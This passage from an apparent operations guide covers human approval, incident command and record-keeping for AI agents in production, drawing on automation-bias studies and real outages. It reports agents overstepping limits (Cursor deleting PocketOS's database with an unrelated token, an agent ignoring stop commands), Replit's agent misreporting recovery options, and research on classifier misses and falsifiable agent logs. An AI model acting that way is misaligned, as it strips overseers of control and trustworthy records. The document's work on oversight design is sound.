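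Automatic isolation is therefore a good choice for laptops even if the agent is wrong half the time. The decision would be much closer for a payment server that costs $200,000 to isolate by mistake. Human approval becomes worthwhile for that server once the approver catches about half of the false alarms.

### How many mistakes approvers catch

Companies rarely measure q, although the case for approval depends on it. The best figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks the agent's commands so the user does not have to approve each one.

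Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

With an approver who catches 13.6%, the riskier rollback costs $98,400, barely less than it would without her. After 50 requests, requiring her approval would be worse than acting automatically.

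These figures may be too pessimistic for an incident, because the testers had no project of their own to lose, while an on-call engineer knows the service and has to deal with the consequences. But the test commands were obviously dangerous, and a request to restart a plausible but wrong cluster would be harder to recognize as a mistake. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

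In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But people reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, perhaps because a plan gives them something to disagree with. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger. Many users also avoid permission requests. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

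As users gain experience, they give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this freedom grows with experience. According to Anthropic's account, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Watching and interrupting is a sensible way to supervise an hour of coding, but it works less well for a database restart, which is over in seconds.

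Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. In the model, an instant check with q = 0.89 would cut the cost of the riskier rollback to $11,000, but that estimate is probably too optimistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the design, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

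The classifier also receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not what the agent's tools return, so that text planted in a file or web page cannot mislead it. It might have detected that the engineer in the wrong-cluster case had asked only for an investigation, but it could not have found the error in the catalogue. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. A company could use a classifier to keep routine requests away from the approver, so that she sees five a week and has the patience to read them.

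### Why people trust the machine

The problem is much older than language models. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond to an event. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

The aid failed to report six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong instructions for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, so q in the model was about 0.35. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, so removing it would not have improved their overall performance.

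Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students that they must check. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after normal training), but they missed just as many events that the aid had failed to report. A retailer that responds to a bad restart by adding a second approver and a red warning may therefore add delay with very little benefit.

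Professionals doing their own work may be considerably less prone to automation bias than students in a simulator. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting strong automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that matched their real job. This is a good reason to send approval requests to someone on the team that runs the service rather than to whichever administrator is on shift.

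*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. For someone approving a rollback, a link to the failing payment records would probably be more useful than three paragraphs of the agent's reasoning.

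Another technique is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The approver could name the release she suspects before opening the proposal. This takes time, but at $2,000 a minute and with $1 million at stake, an extra minute pays for itself if it raises q by more than two percentage points. Extra time may not always raise q. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that research on time pressure and automation bias has produced conflicting results.

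### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Approvers may pay more attention if they have to answer for the result. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation.

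Results for pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios with similar traps, and imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, and Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported similar links, but the same few researchers wrote all of these papers.

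Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, later gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, studied 40 people working alongside an AI system, but sharing resources is a different skill from catching errors.

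Accountability can also make decisions worse. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) notes that people sometimes decide less well when they try to anticipate what someone else wants. For example, an approver who expects a complaint about every lost minute will learn to approve quickly.

These studies are small, their results are mixed, and none involved an outage. Holding approvers accountable for accuracy is reasonable, but there is no good reason to expect it to raise q from 0.05 to 0.5.

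### When the approver is not in control

If the approver could not have caught the error in the time she had, she did not control the outcome, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. Whoever designed the approval step should answer for the error, because they decided what the request would show, who would receive it, how many requests she would get in a night and how long she would have. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users.

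For OPS-014, Tilley should answer for the content of the request, and the chief technology officer for the staffing that determines who reads it at 3 a.m. Both should be able to explain why they expected the approver to prevent more harm than the delay would cause, and it is not enough to say that a human approved the request.

The company can test its expectation of how often approvers catch wrong proposals by putting some into drills, with the command disconnected so that approving it does nothing. A fairly small number can expose a bad design. Approvers who normally catch at least 12% of wrong proposals, the minimum in the example, would have less than a 5% chance of missing 24 in a row. If that happens, the company should change or remove the approval step.

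Approvers would also benefit from a third button, marked "I can't judge this", that passes the problem to an engineer. If they press it often, the designer can tell that the request is inadequate.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no approval step between its trading software and the market, and its supervisors could not keep up when the software failed. The software was an ordinary program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

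In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function used to stop sending orders once a customer's request was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that tracked this and had not retested the function.

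When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent orders for them without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had chances to notice the error. The firm's systems sent them 97 e-mails mentioning it before the market opened, but the e-mails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. As trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, which the position would have passed in about a second if it grew at a steady rate, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit either, so the person watching had to remember it, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

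Engineers then made things worse while trying to fix the problem. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. They were trying to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading, and Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

Knight needed a program to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones and stop sending orders when they didn't match, because no person could have reviewed millions of orders one by one. Another trading group at the company already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

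The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule on market access controls. Its findings focused on the missing checks, limits and instructions rather than on the technician who overlooked a server. The SEC also criticised the chief executive's annual certificate, which said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he was required to certify that the controls themselves complied.

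### Alternatives to approval

A company can also slow an agent down, limit what it can reach or stop it automatically. The table compares four such arrangements with human approval for the riskier rollback. The assumptions are invented, so the resulting figures matter less than which quantity each arrangement changes.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Average cost | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
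| Attentive approval | Six-minute wait; approver catches 50% of errors | $62,000 | The outage continues |
| Veto window | Two-minute wait; someone stops 20% of errors | $84,000 | The agent acts |
| Rate limit | A tenth of customers for five minutes, then the rest; software catches 80% of errors in between | $37,000 | The rollback continues if the check passes |
| Holding action | Loss falls to $500 a minute; approver takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of errors | $30,000 | The hold lasts until it expires |
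| Automatic stop | Software halts a wrong rollback after 40% of the harm | $40,000 | The agent stays stopped |

In a veto window, the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead after a short wait, such as two minutes, unless someone objects. An unanswered page doesn't prolong the outage, but silence counts as consent. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that automated advice is brittle because its designers cannot foresee every condition. People most need to object in those unforeseen cases, but two minutes may be too short for them to realise it. A veto window suits a busy control room in the afternoon, but at 3 a.m. it is effectively automatic action with a two-minute delay. Whoever chose it should be as accountable for the result as if they had chosen automatic action.

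The objection also has to reach something that can block the action. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her e-mails in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the process by hand. A veto should therefore go to the program that holds the agent's credentials.

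A rate limit reduces H instead of raising q. In the example, the agent rolls back the release for a tenth of customers, and software checks for damage before the agent continues. This beats attentive approval if the software catches more than about 52% of harmful rollbacks. The software can miss damage that takes longer to appear. Double charges, for example, might not show up within five minutes unless someone has written a check for them, and if they were missed, the rest of the customers would get the bad version too.

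A reversible holding action gives people more time to decide by making the outage less expensive while they think. In the payment outage, the agent could limit how often checkout pages retry, which would relieve the service without touching any stored payments. The approver could then spend 20 minutes reviewing the rollback, at a cost of $10,000. During an intrusion, isolating a laptop for an hour also gives people time to decide. The calculation assumes that the hold itself does no harm, so the hold needs its own action contract and a test of how to undo it. Some failures have no useful hold, and inventing one during the outage adds another untested change.

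Automatic stops are popular with the people who govern AI. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports a survey of 370 executives, 80.2% of whom rated safeguards that automatically block an agent for breaking policy as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Claude Code has a stop of this kind, which hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. This would catch an agent that keeps trying forbidden commands, but not one that makes a single mistake using a permitted command. Catching that mistake requires a trigger based on measurements of the service, such as the number of failed payments or mismatched orders.

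The designer also has to decide what state a stop leaves the system in. Disconnecting Knight's software would have been safe at any moment, because it would have sent no more orders. Stopping a rollback halfway leaves some servers on each version, which may be worse than running either version on all of them, so the stop should wait for the current batch to finish and then page an engineer. Similarly, if a hold expires while the approver is still reading, the full loss returns, so the on-call engineer should get a warning ten minutes before then and be able to extend the hold once.

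## Commanding an incident in which an agent acts

An incident commander may take charge of an outage that an agent has already been working on for ten minutes. This is more likely when the company lets agents answer alerts before people do. In August 2026, two bloggers writing a day apart took very different views of letting agents respond first.

### Who takes the first page

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should answer pages, the alerts that call engineers to incidents. Companies put engineers on call because only a person could read the monitoring data and decide whether anything was wrong. They set alerts to ignore small changes because each alert could wake someone. An agent can investigate at very little cost, so it could also look into faint signals, such as response times that have crept up by 3%. Agents also write much of the code now, and software changes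 faster than people can work out what broke. Tane would put agents on the on-call rota and give them a tool for paging a person when they are stuck.

Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has a stake in it. His practical advice is more cautious than his title. He suggests that a team start with its noisiest alert, give the agent read access, and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks, counting what the engineers found and the agent missed. A team should also count the times the agent was confidently wrong, because in those cases it wouldn't page anybody.

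In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some teams to follow this advice and their agents to fix many failures. He worries about a complex failure in which the agents try a repair, make things worse and try again, all before a person joins. Responders would then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents did to it. They may even have to fight agents that keep making changes. He argues that a system needs to be complex to control many kinds of failure, but that complex systems are harder for people to predict. He points to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, where OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways that no colleague would.

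The two mainly differ over whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond its ability. Hochstein is predicting an incident and has no example from operations work. But the diagnosis tests described earlier support his worry, because an agent that has found only one of two causes has no reason to page anyone.

Google's arrangement falls somewhere in between. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent Google designed to respond first to production alerts. It repairs minor incidents on its own, but an engineer has to approve its changes for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, it passes the incident to an engineer with a history of its investigation. A separate program carries out each change and requests human approval when the risk looks unusually high, so escalation does not depend only on the agent's own assessment. Google reports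 that AI Operator has run across thousands of incidents but gives no figure for how many it made worse. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that Google's engineers still required a person to verify repairs proposed by a related command-line tool, though they expected to need this less over time.

Letting an agent investigate first seems sensible almost everywhere, because a wrong guess does little harm until somebody acts on it. For changes, a simple rule would address much of Hochstein's worry: if an agent has made one kind of change to a service and starts a different kind within the hour, software pages a person, however confident the agent is. This will wake some people unnecessarily, but responders will join before the agent has tried ten things.

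### The commander's procedure

Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents keeps a basic principle of ordinary incident response: "Someone must be in command." The commander needs clear authority more than technical depth, because experts can advise her. The guidance mostly concerns AI systems that produce harmful content, but the principle matters at least as much when an agent can change servers.

The commander should first ask which agents can change the affected systems, what they have changed in the last hour and what they can still do without approval. The ownership records should show their permissions. The security team can list every account that has recently changed the service, which will also reveal any agent that an engineer started from her laptop and forgot to mention. The list should also include ordinary automation, such as a program that adds servers when traffic rises.

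She then decides whether pre-authorised changes continue. Until somebody knows the cause, she can't tell whether the action contracts fit this failure. A sensible default is to freeze changes to the affected services and anything they depend on, while agents keep reading logs and making proposals. Microsoft similarly advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. Freezing every agent in the company would usually be a mistake, because most of the 38 services OPS-014 looks after may still need stalled servers restarted. During an intrusion, a general freeze would also stop the agent that isolates infected laptops. The commander should announce her decision on the call and say when she will reconsider it, or the freeze may outlast the incident.

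Each active agent needs one person to watch it. PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, a training guide, bans the phrase "Can someone...", because everyone tends to assume that somebody else will do it. PagerDuty's commanders give each task to a named person with a time limit and wait for a reply. A commander might say, "Marek, please watch OPS-014 and tell me before it changes anything. I'll come back to you in five minutes." A commander who assigns nobody has to watch the agent herself, and she can't follow its logs while directing the response. O'Reilly's *Scaling the Incident Response* puts the usual limit at five to seven people per manager, but an agent can make several proposals in the time a colleague makes one, so starting with one supervisor per agent is safer.

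The supervisor passes the agent's proposals to an approver who knows the system, normally someone from the service owner's team. The approver judges whether the command is right for that system, and the commander judges the timing. PagerDuty's commanders ask everyone on the call for "strong objections" before going ahead with a plan, so that a quiet specialist can speak up without everybody having to vote. Some products let only certain administrators press Approve. If the person who knows the system isn't one of them, an administrator should press it only after getting a clear yes from her, and the record should name both people.

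The commander also has to keep an agent and an engineer, or two agents, from changing the same system at once. People can follow a spoken instruction that only the operations team may make changes, but for agents she needs a lock, a program that lets only one person or agent at a time change each service. The control program that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe checks for concurrent actions before it makes a change. The lock has to last for the whole change, because a check made at the start can be out of date by the end.

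### The AWS outage of October 2025

An out-of-date check of this kind started an AWS outage that lasted more than 14 hours. The automation was ordinary software rather than AI, but an agent could easily cause the same problems for engineers.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three copies of a program maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Each copy checked only once, before it began, that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use. Late on 19 October, one copy was running far behind when a second copy installed a newer list. The slow copy overwrote that list with an old one, which the second copy then deleted during its routine clean-up. This removed all the addresses for DynamoDB's main entry point in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. The programs could not repair the damage,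 so engineers had to intervene by hand. They identified the source within 50 minutes but did not restore all the addresses until 2:25 a.m.

The recovery then caused new failures. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had to reconnect so many of them that its attempts timed out. AWS had no procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and began restarting machines at 4:14 a.m. Later, new servers went into use before their network settings had arrived. Health checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, alternately failed and passed, and an automatic failover removed working capacity. AWS's monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors, and switched it back on at 2:09 p.m.

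The failover probably worked as its designers intended, but it relied on misleading health checks. A commander should therefore ask whether the incident has corrupted the data that an agent is using. AWS took almost three hours to switch the failover off. Its own account attributes the decisions only to "engineers", so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had suggested switching it off earlier. AWS set a good example by waiting until the underlying servers had recovered before it turned the failover back on. It also disabled the address programs worldwide until it could fix them, although they had failed in only one region.

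### Stopping an agent and handing over

The commander should use the narrowest stop that reliably ends the harm. *When the Playbook Breaks*, a Cloud Security Alliance article (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026), recommends being able to revoke an agent's access to one connected system within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. Google also has a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause every agent's current actions, block new ones or require all agents to get approval before acting. If a narrow stop doesn't work at once, the security team should revoke all the agent's credentials. The supervisor then has to look for commands the agent already sent, because the cloud platform may still be carrying them out.

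In a long outage, a tired commander should hand over command. At PagerDuty, she briefs her successor privately and announces the change on the call, and the new commander introduces himself. The successor may be her deputy, who also keeps track of timers. PagerDuty's *Different Roles* calls the deputy a "hot standby". If agents are involved, the briefing should cover which agents are active, who supervises each one, what is frozen, who holds each lock and when any temporary measure expires. Proposals still waiting for approval should lapse, so that nobody approves a change the new commander doesn't know about.

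### Can the commander overrule the agent owner?

Suppose the commander orders OPS-014 to stop, and its owner, Tilley, objects that it is halfway through a useful repair. There are good reasons to let the commander outrank agent owners, just as incident commanders at PagerDuty outrank executives. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners of an AI incident, including the security team and the privacy or legal office, and warn that nobody responds if their roles are unclear. Tilley also has a stake in her agent's reputation and may not know what else is going wrong.

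On the other hand, the commander may know very little about the agent, and stopping it halfway could leave a service with too few machines. Under pressure, she might also order it to do something nobody has tested, such as restarting a database, and it would be unfair to hold Tilley accountable for that.

A workable rule lets the commander stop or freeze any agent, or narrow its permissions, without its owner's consent. Neither she nor Tilley can widen those permissions during the incident beyond what the signatories agreed beforehand. If the response needs a change the agent isn't permitted to make, an engineer makes it by hand and the commander answers for ordering it. A stopped agent restarts only when the commander agrees and Tilley or Dudek switches it back on. Tilley can also stop the agent, but she must tell the commander, who may be relying on it.

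This rule will sometimes prolong an outage, for instance when an agent with slightly wider permissions could repair 30 services in a minute. A company worried about this should write an emergency action contract in advance, so that the decision to widen permissions doesn't depend on who is most persuasive during the incident.

PagerDuty's guide advises the commander to ask an executive who tries to overrule her, "Do you wish to take command?" The executive must then either take on the whole job or stop interrupting. The question works less well for Tilley, who might take command just to keep her agent running. An agent's owner should command an incident involving that agent only if no other trained commander is available.

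### Actions taken before anyone was in command

Although the commander holds every role that nobody else has taken, she should not be accountable for what an agent did before she arrived. She could not have prevented those actions, and people would be less willing to take command if they had to answer for them. Someone is still accountable, because someone decided beforehand to let the agent act.

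Companies already give people similar freedom. GitLab's *Incident Roles* lets an engineer responding to an outage return recently changed features to their previous state without asking permission. The people who wrote that policy should answer for it if it is bad, and an engineer who switches back the wrong feature should answer for that mistake. An agent can't answer for a mistake, so the signatories of its action contract have to answer for both the policy and how the agent applied it. An approver still answers for what she could see at the time.

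The commander becomes accountable for pre-authorised actions once she knows about them and lets them continue. This rule alone would let a commander avoid accountability by not asking what the agent was doing. The company should therefore set a deadline, such as five minutes after she takes command, after which she is accountable for letting the actions continue even if she never asked about them. If she did ask and nobody could tell her because the ownership record was missing or wrong, the agent owner has to explain the problem with the record.

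It also helps to keep the period without a commander short. The first person to acknowledge the alert can take command until she hands it over. If a call seems to have no commander, PagerDuty expects anyone on it who is trained for the role to ask whether there is one and to take command if nobody replies. An agent should never be the commander, even if it opened the incident.

### A 20-minute example

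In this invented incident, an online shop's basket service runs on 12 web servers, each with 25 connections to a shared database. Other services use another 120, so 420 of the database's 500 connections are in use. OPS-014 may restart one server or add up to 20 without asking. Its contract for adding servers does not yet require the database to have spare connections.

| Time | What happens | Who answers, and for what |
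|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | One basket server stalls | The service owner, for the service |
| 14:02 | OPS-014 restarts the server, and baskets work normally again by 14:04 | Tilley and the service owner, for allowing restarts |
| 14:06 | Baskets slow down again because a large finance report is overloading the database | The database owner, for letting reports slow live services |
| 14:07 | The on-call engineer acknowledges an alert and takes command | The commander, for directing the response from now on |
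| 14:09 | She learns that OPS-014 restarted a server and can still add more. She lets it continue because the restart worked, and names no supervisor | The commander, for both decisions |
| 14:11 | OPS-014 adds eight servers, which need 200 connections. Only 80 are free, so baskets and other services start to fail | Tilley and the service owner, for the missing requirement; the commander, for letting the agent add servers before anyone knew the cause |
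| 14:13 | An engineer notices servers that nobody on the call added. The commander freezes OPS-014 and asks Dudek to supervise it | The commander, for the freeze |
| 14:15 | OPS-014 proposes removing four of the original servers, which are failing their health checks. A database engineer refuses, because they have only lost their connections | The database engineer, as approver, for refusing |
| 14:16 | The operations lead removes the eight new servers by hand | The commander, for the order; the operations lead, for carrying it out correctly |
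| 14:18 | Connections fall back to 420, and the database engineer stops the report | The database engineer, for stopping the right job |
| 14:20 | Baskets meet their speed target. OPS-014 stays frozen | Tilley, for correcting the contract before she switches the agent back on |

The commander's mistake at 14:09 was easy to make. The successful restart showed that the agent could restart a server, but it did not show that adding eight servers would help. Freezing the agent would have done little harm, since baskets would only have stayed slow until someone found the report. Still, she had been in command for two minutes and nobody had mentioned the connection limit, while the people who signed the contract had had months to think of it. If OPS-014 had added the servers at 14:06, before she took command, only the signers would have had to explain it.

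OPS-014 had no permission to touch a database, yet it used up all the connections to one. The database owner had not signed the contract because the agent was never supposed to act on her system. Anyone whose system could fail because of the agent's actions should sign too.

### Signs of lost command

In the example, the first sign of lost command was eight servers that nobody on the call had added. There are several others:

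- Nobody can say which agents can still make changes.
- A repair comes undone, and nobody on the call undid it.
- Someone who isn't on the call is approving the agent's proposals.
- Two people have given the agent conflicting instructions.
- The commander is reading the agent's logs herself.
- Changes keep appearing after the order to stop.

Any of these is a good reason to pause all changes by people and agents for a minute or two, unless a change is stopping harm that is still spreading. The commander says that she is in charge, the supervisors read out the changes so far, and she decides again what can continue. If changes appear after a stop, the security team should revoke the agent's credentials before anyone tries to work out why. The pause may prolong the outage slightly, but without it engineers and agents could keep reacting to each other's changes for much longer, as Hochstein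 fears. It also gives the communications lead something definite to tell people outside the call, who Microsoft warns will tolerate problems but not uncertainty about whether anyone is in control.

### The decision record

After the incident, somebody has to establish what OPS-014 did at 14:11 and who allowed it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an investigator needs: the action and its exact details, the context, the policy that applied, the chain of people and systems responsible, and protection against later changes to the record. The context includes failed attempts. For example, an agent might try to send an email, fail a policy check, change the wording and send it. If the log shows only the second attempt, an investigator can't tell whether the agent was trying to get round the policy. One missing detail can make it impossible to decide whether an agent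 broke a rule, however much else the log contains.

The record of the second action in the example might look like this.

| What the record must show | Entry for 14:11 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Add eight servers to the basket service | Program that holds the agent's credentials |
| Evidence the agent used | Slow pages and busy servers, with no count of database connections | Agent's own log |
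| Rule that allowed it | Contract for adding servers, signed by Tilley and the service owner | Approval system |
| Human decision | At 14:09, the commander let pre-authorised changes continue | Note-taker on the call |
| Result | Eight servers started, and the database refused 120 connections | Cloud platform and database |

Only one row comes from the agent's own log. An agent's account can be badly wrong. Replit's agent, for example, told its user that the deleted database could not be restored, when it could. Automatic logs are better evidence, but the software that runs the agent usually writes them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them this software alone wrote the record. In 19 of 28 test runs, one widely used program, run as released, left out actions that the model had requested.

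The researchers also made another program write 28 false records, which they protected with a hash chain, a digital seal that reveals later changes. All 28 passed verification because the seal could not detect whether a record was false when the program wrote it.

Careful reading doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers altered one place in each record, an AI reader noticed 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another noticed 85% of the altered copies but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37% of the altered copies. AI readers also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. A company should therefore be wary of a timeline that an AI system has written from an agent's log.

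A second log, kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. By comparing the two logs, Dai and colleagues found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They used coding tasks and planted the alterations themselves, so the rates could be quite different in a real outage. A company still needs some independent record, because it can't find a missing entry by checking a log against itself.

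Approvals need independent evidence too. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the policy. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log, so nobody could tell whether the agent had permission. Zhao treats the lost log as a failure in its own right but not as proof of a violation.

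In the wrong-cluster case, the retailer should have recorded the approval, tied to the exact command, in a log the agent could not write to. Even a perfect approval record would not show what the approver understood, so the retailer should also have saved the request exactly as she saw it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that the developer build the logging, the deployer configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keep their logs consistent. Inside the company, the security team should keep the second log, because investigators may use it to judge Tilley's work. A note-taker also has to write down decisions made on the call, since no software would record that the commander let OPS-014 continue.

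The supervisor should copy the agent's logs before anyone restarts or reinstalls it. Investigators can't rely on running the agent again to see what happened, because the same prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, as Meghnagi and colleagues point out. They recommend keeping the prompts, outputs, tool calls and searches, along with the identity of the person or system behind each one. When several agents work together, a shared identifier should link their actions.

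These logs often contain personal data, which is a good reason to limit who can read them and how long the company keeps them. But Microsoft warns that strict privacy settings can leave investigators with too little evidence, and advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident. The retailer might keep full logs for 90 days, since customers may not notice a wrong charge until their next statement, and keep the entries about a known incident until it has settled every claim.

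## Restoring service, notifying those affected and paying for the damage

By 14:20 the basket service is fast again. But suppose that while the database was refusing connections, the shop took payment from 300 customers without recording their orders. None of these customers knows yet, and most will find out when their orders don't arrive.

The shop now has five duties. The people and time limits in the table are suggestions for a company's own policy, except where the law sets a deadline.

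| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Incident commander; agent owner once the incident closes | Anyone the fault could still reach | At once |
| Restore service and data | Service owner, under the commander's direction | Customers and teams that rely on the service | Within the recovery time the company has set for that service |
| Notify | Communications lead for customers; a named legal officer for regulators and insurers | Everyone harmed, and any authority with a right to know | Customers the same day; regulators by the legal deadline |
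| Compensate | The company, through its head of customer service | Anyone who lost money | Undisputed sums within five working days |
| Prevent a repeat | Agent owner, service owner and vendor, each for what they control | The people harmed and anyone exposed to the same fault | A temporary block before the agent runs again; a permanent fix by an agreed date |

The duties start in roughly this order but overlap. The communications lead can write to the 300 customers at 15:00, before anyone has found their orders, to tell them that the shop has their money and will send the goods or a refund by Friday. The service owner has not finished restoring the service until her team has matched every payment to an order, which may be days after the pages speed up. The commander's job ends when she closes the incident, so she should hand the service owner a written list of the remaining work.

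### Repair before blame

These duties should begin as soon as somebody finds the harm, even if nobody knows whose fault it was. Working out fault can take weeks, and the customers have no part in it. In the basket incident, it involves Tilley, two service owners, the commander and perhaps the vendor. Delay also adds to the damage. A customer who finds out a week later may have missed a birthday, when same-day notice would have let them order elsewhere.

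Lawyers sometimes object that a prompt repair looks like an admission of fault. A company can reduce that risk by stating that a payment does not admit liability, and the law offers some protection. US federal courts, for example, generally do not let a claimant use a later safety fix to prove earlier negligence. Many insurance policies also require the insurer's consent before the company admits liability or hires specialists. The legal officer should therefore call the insurer on the first day, and the company should agree with the insurer before any incident which emergency costs need no consent.

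A company may also end up paying for someone else's mistake. It can claim the money back later, and it is usually better able to wait than its customers.

The people who owe these duties need the money and authority to carry them out. Tilley's repair budget doesn't cover customers' losses, so the head of customer service needs her own budget. If the 300 orders averaged £70, the shop is holding £21,000 that it has not earned. Returning it costs almost nothing beyond bank fees, so she should be able to do so without anyone's permission, whatever the total. Compensating customers for extra losses, such as an overdraft charge that the payment caused, is a real expense. She might have authority to pay up to £50 per customer and £50,000 per incident for these losses, with an executive on call to approve anything larger.

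The service owner also needs the authority to call on people outside their own team. A repair may depend on a database engineer in another team, or on a supplier for whom nobody has an emergency number.

### How PocketOS got its data back

In April 2026, PocketOS, a small American company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses, depended on such a supplier, Railway, to host its data. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the incident to 24 April.

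The fullest account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database and the backups stored on the same volume.

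The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he wrote his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data. The often-quoted 30 hours therefore covers the disruption only up to when he wrote.

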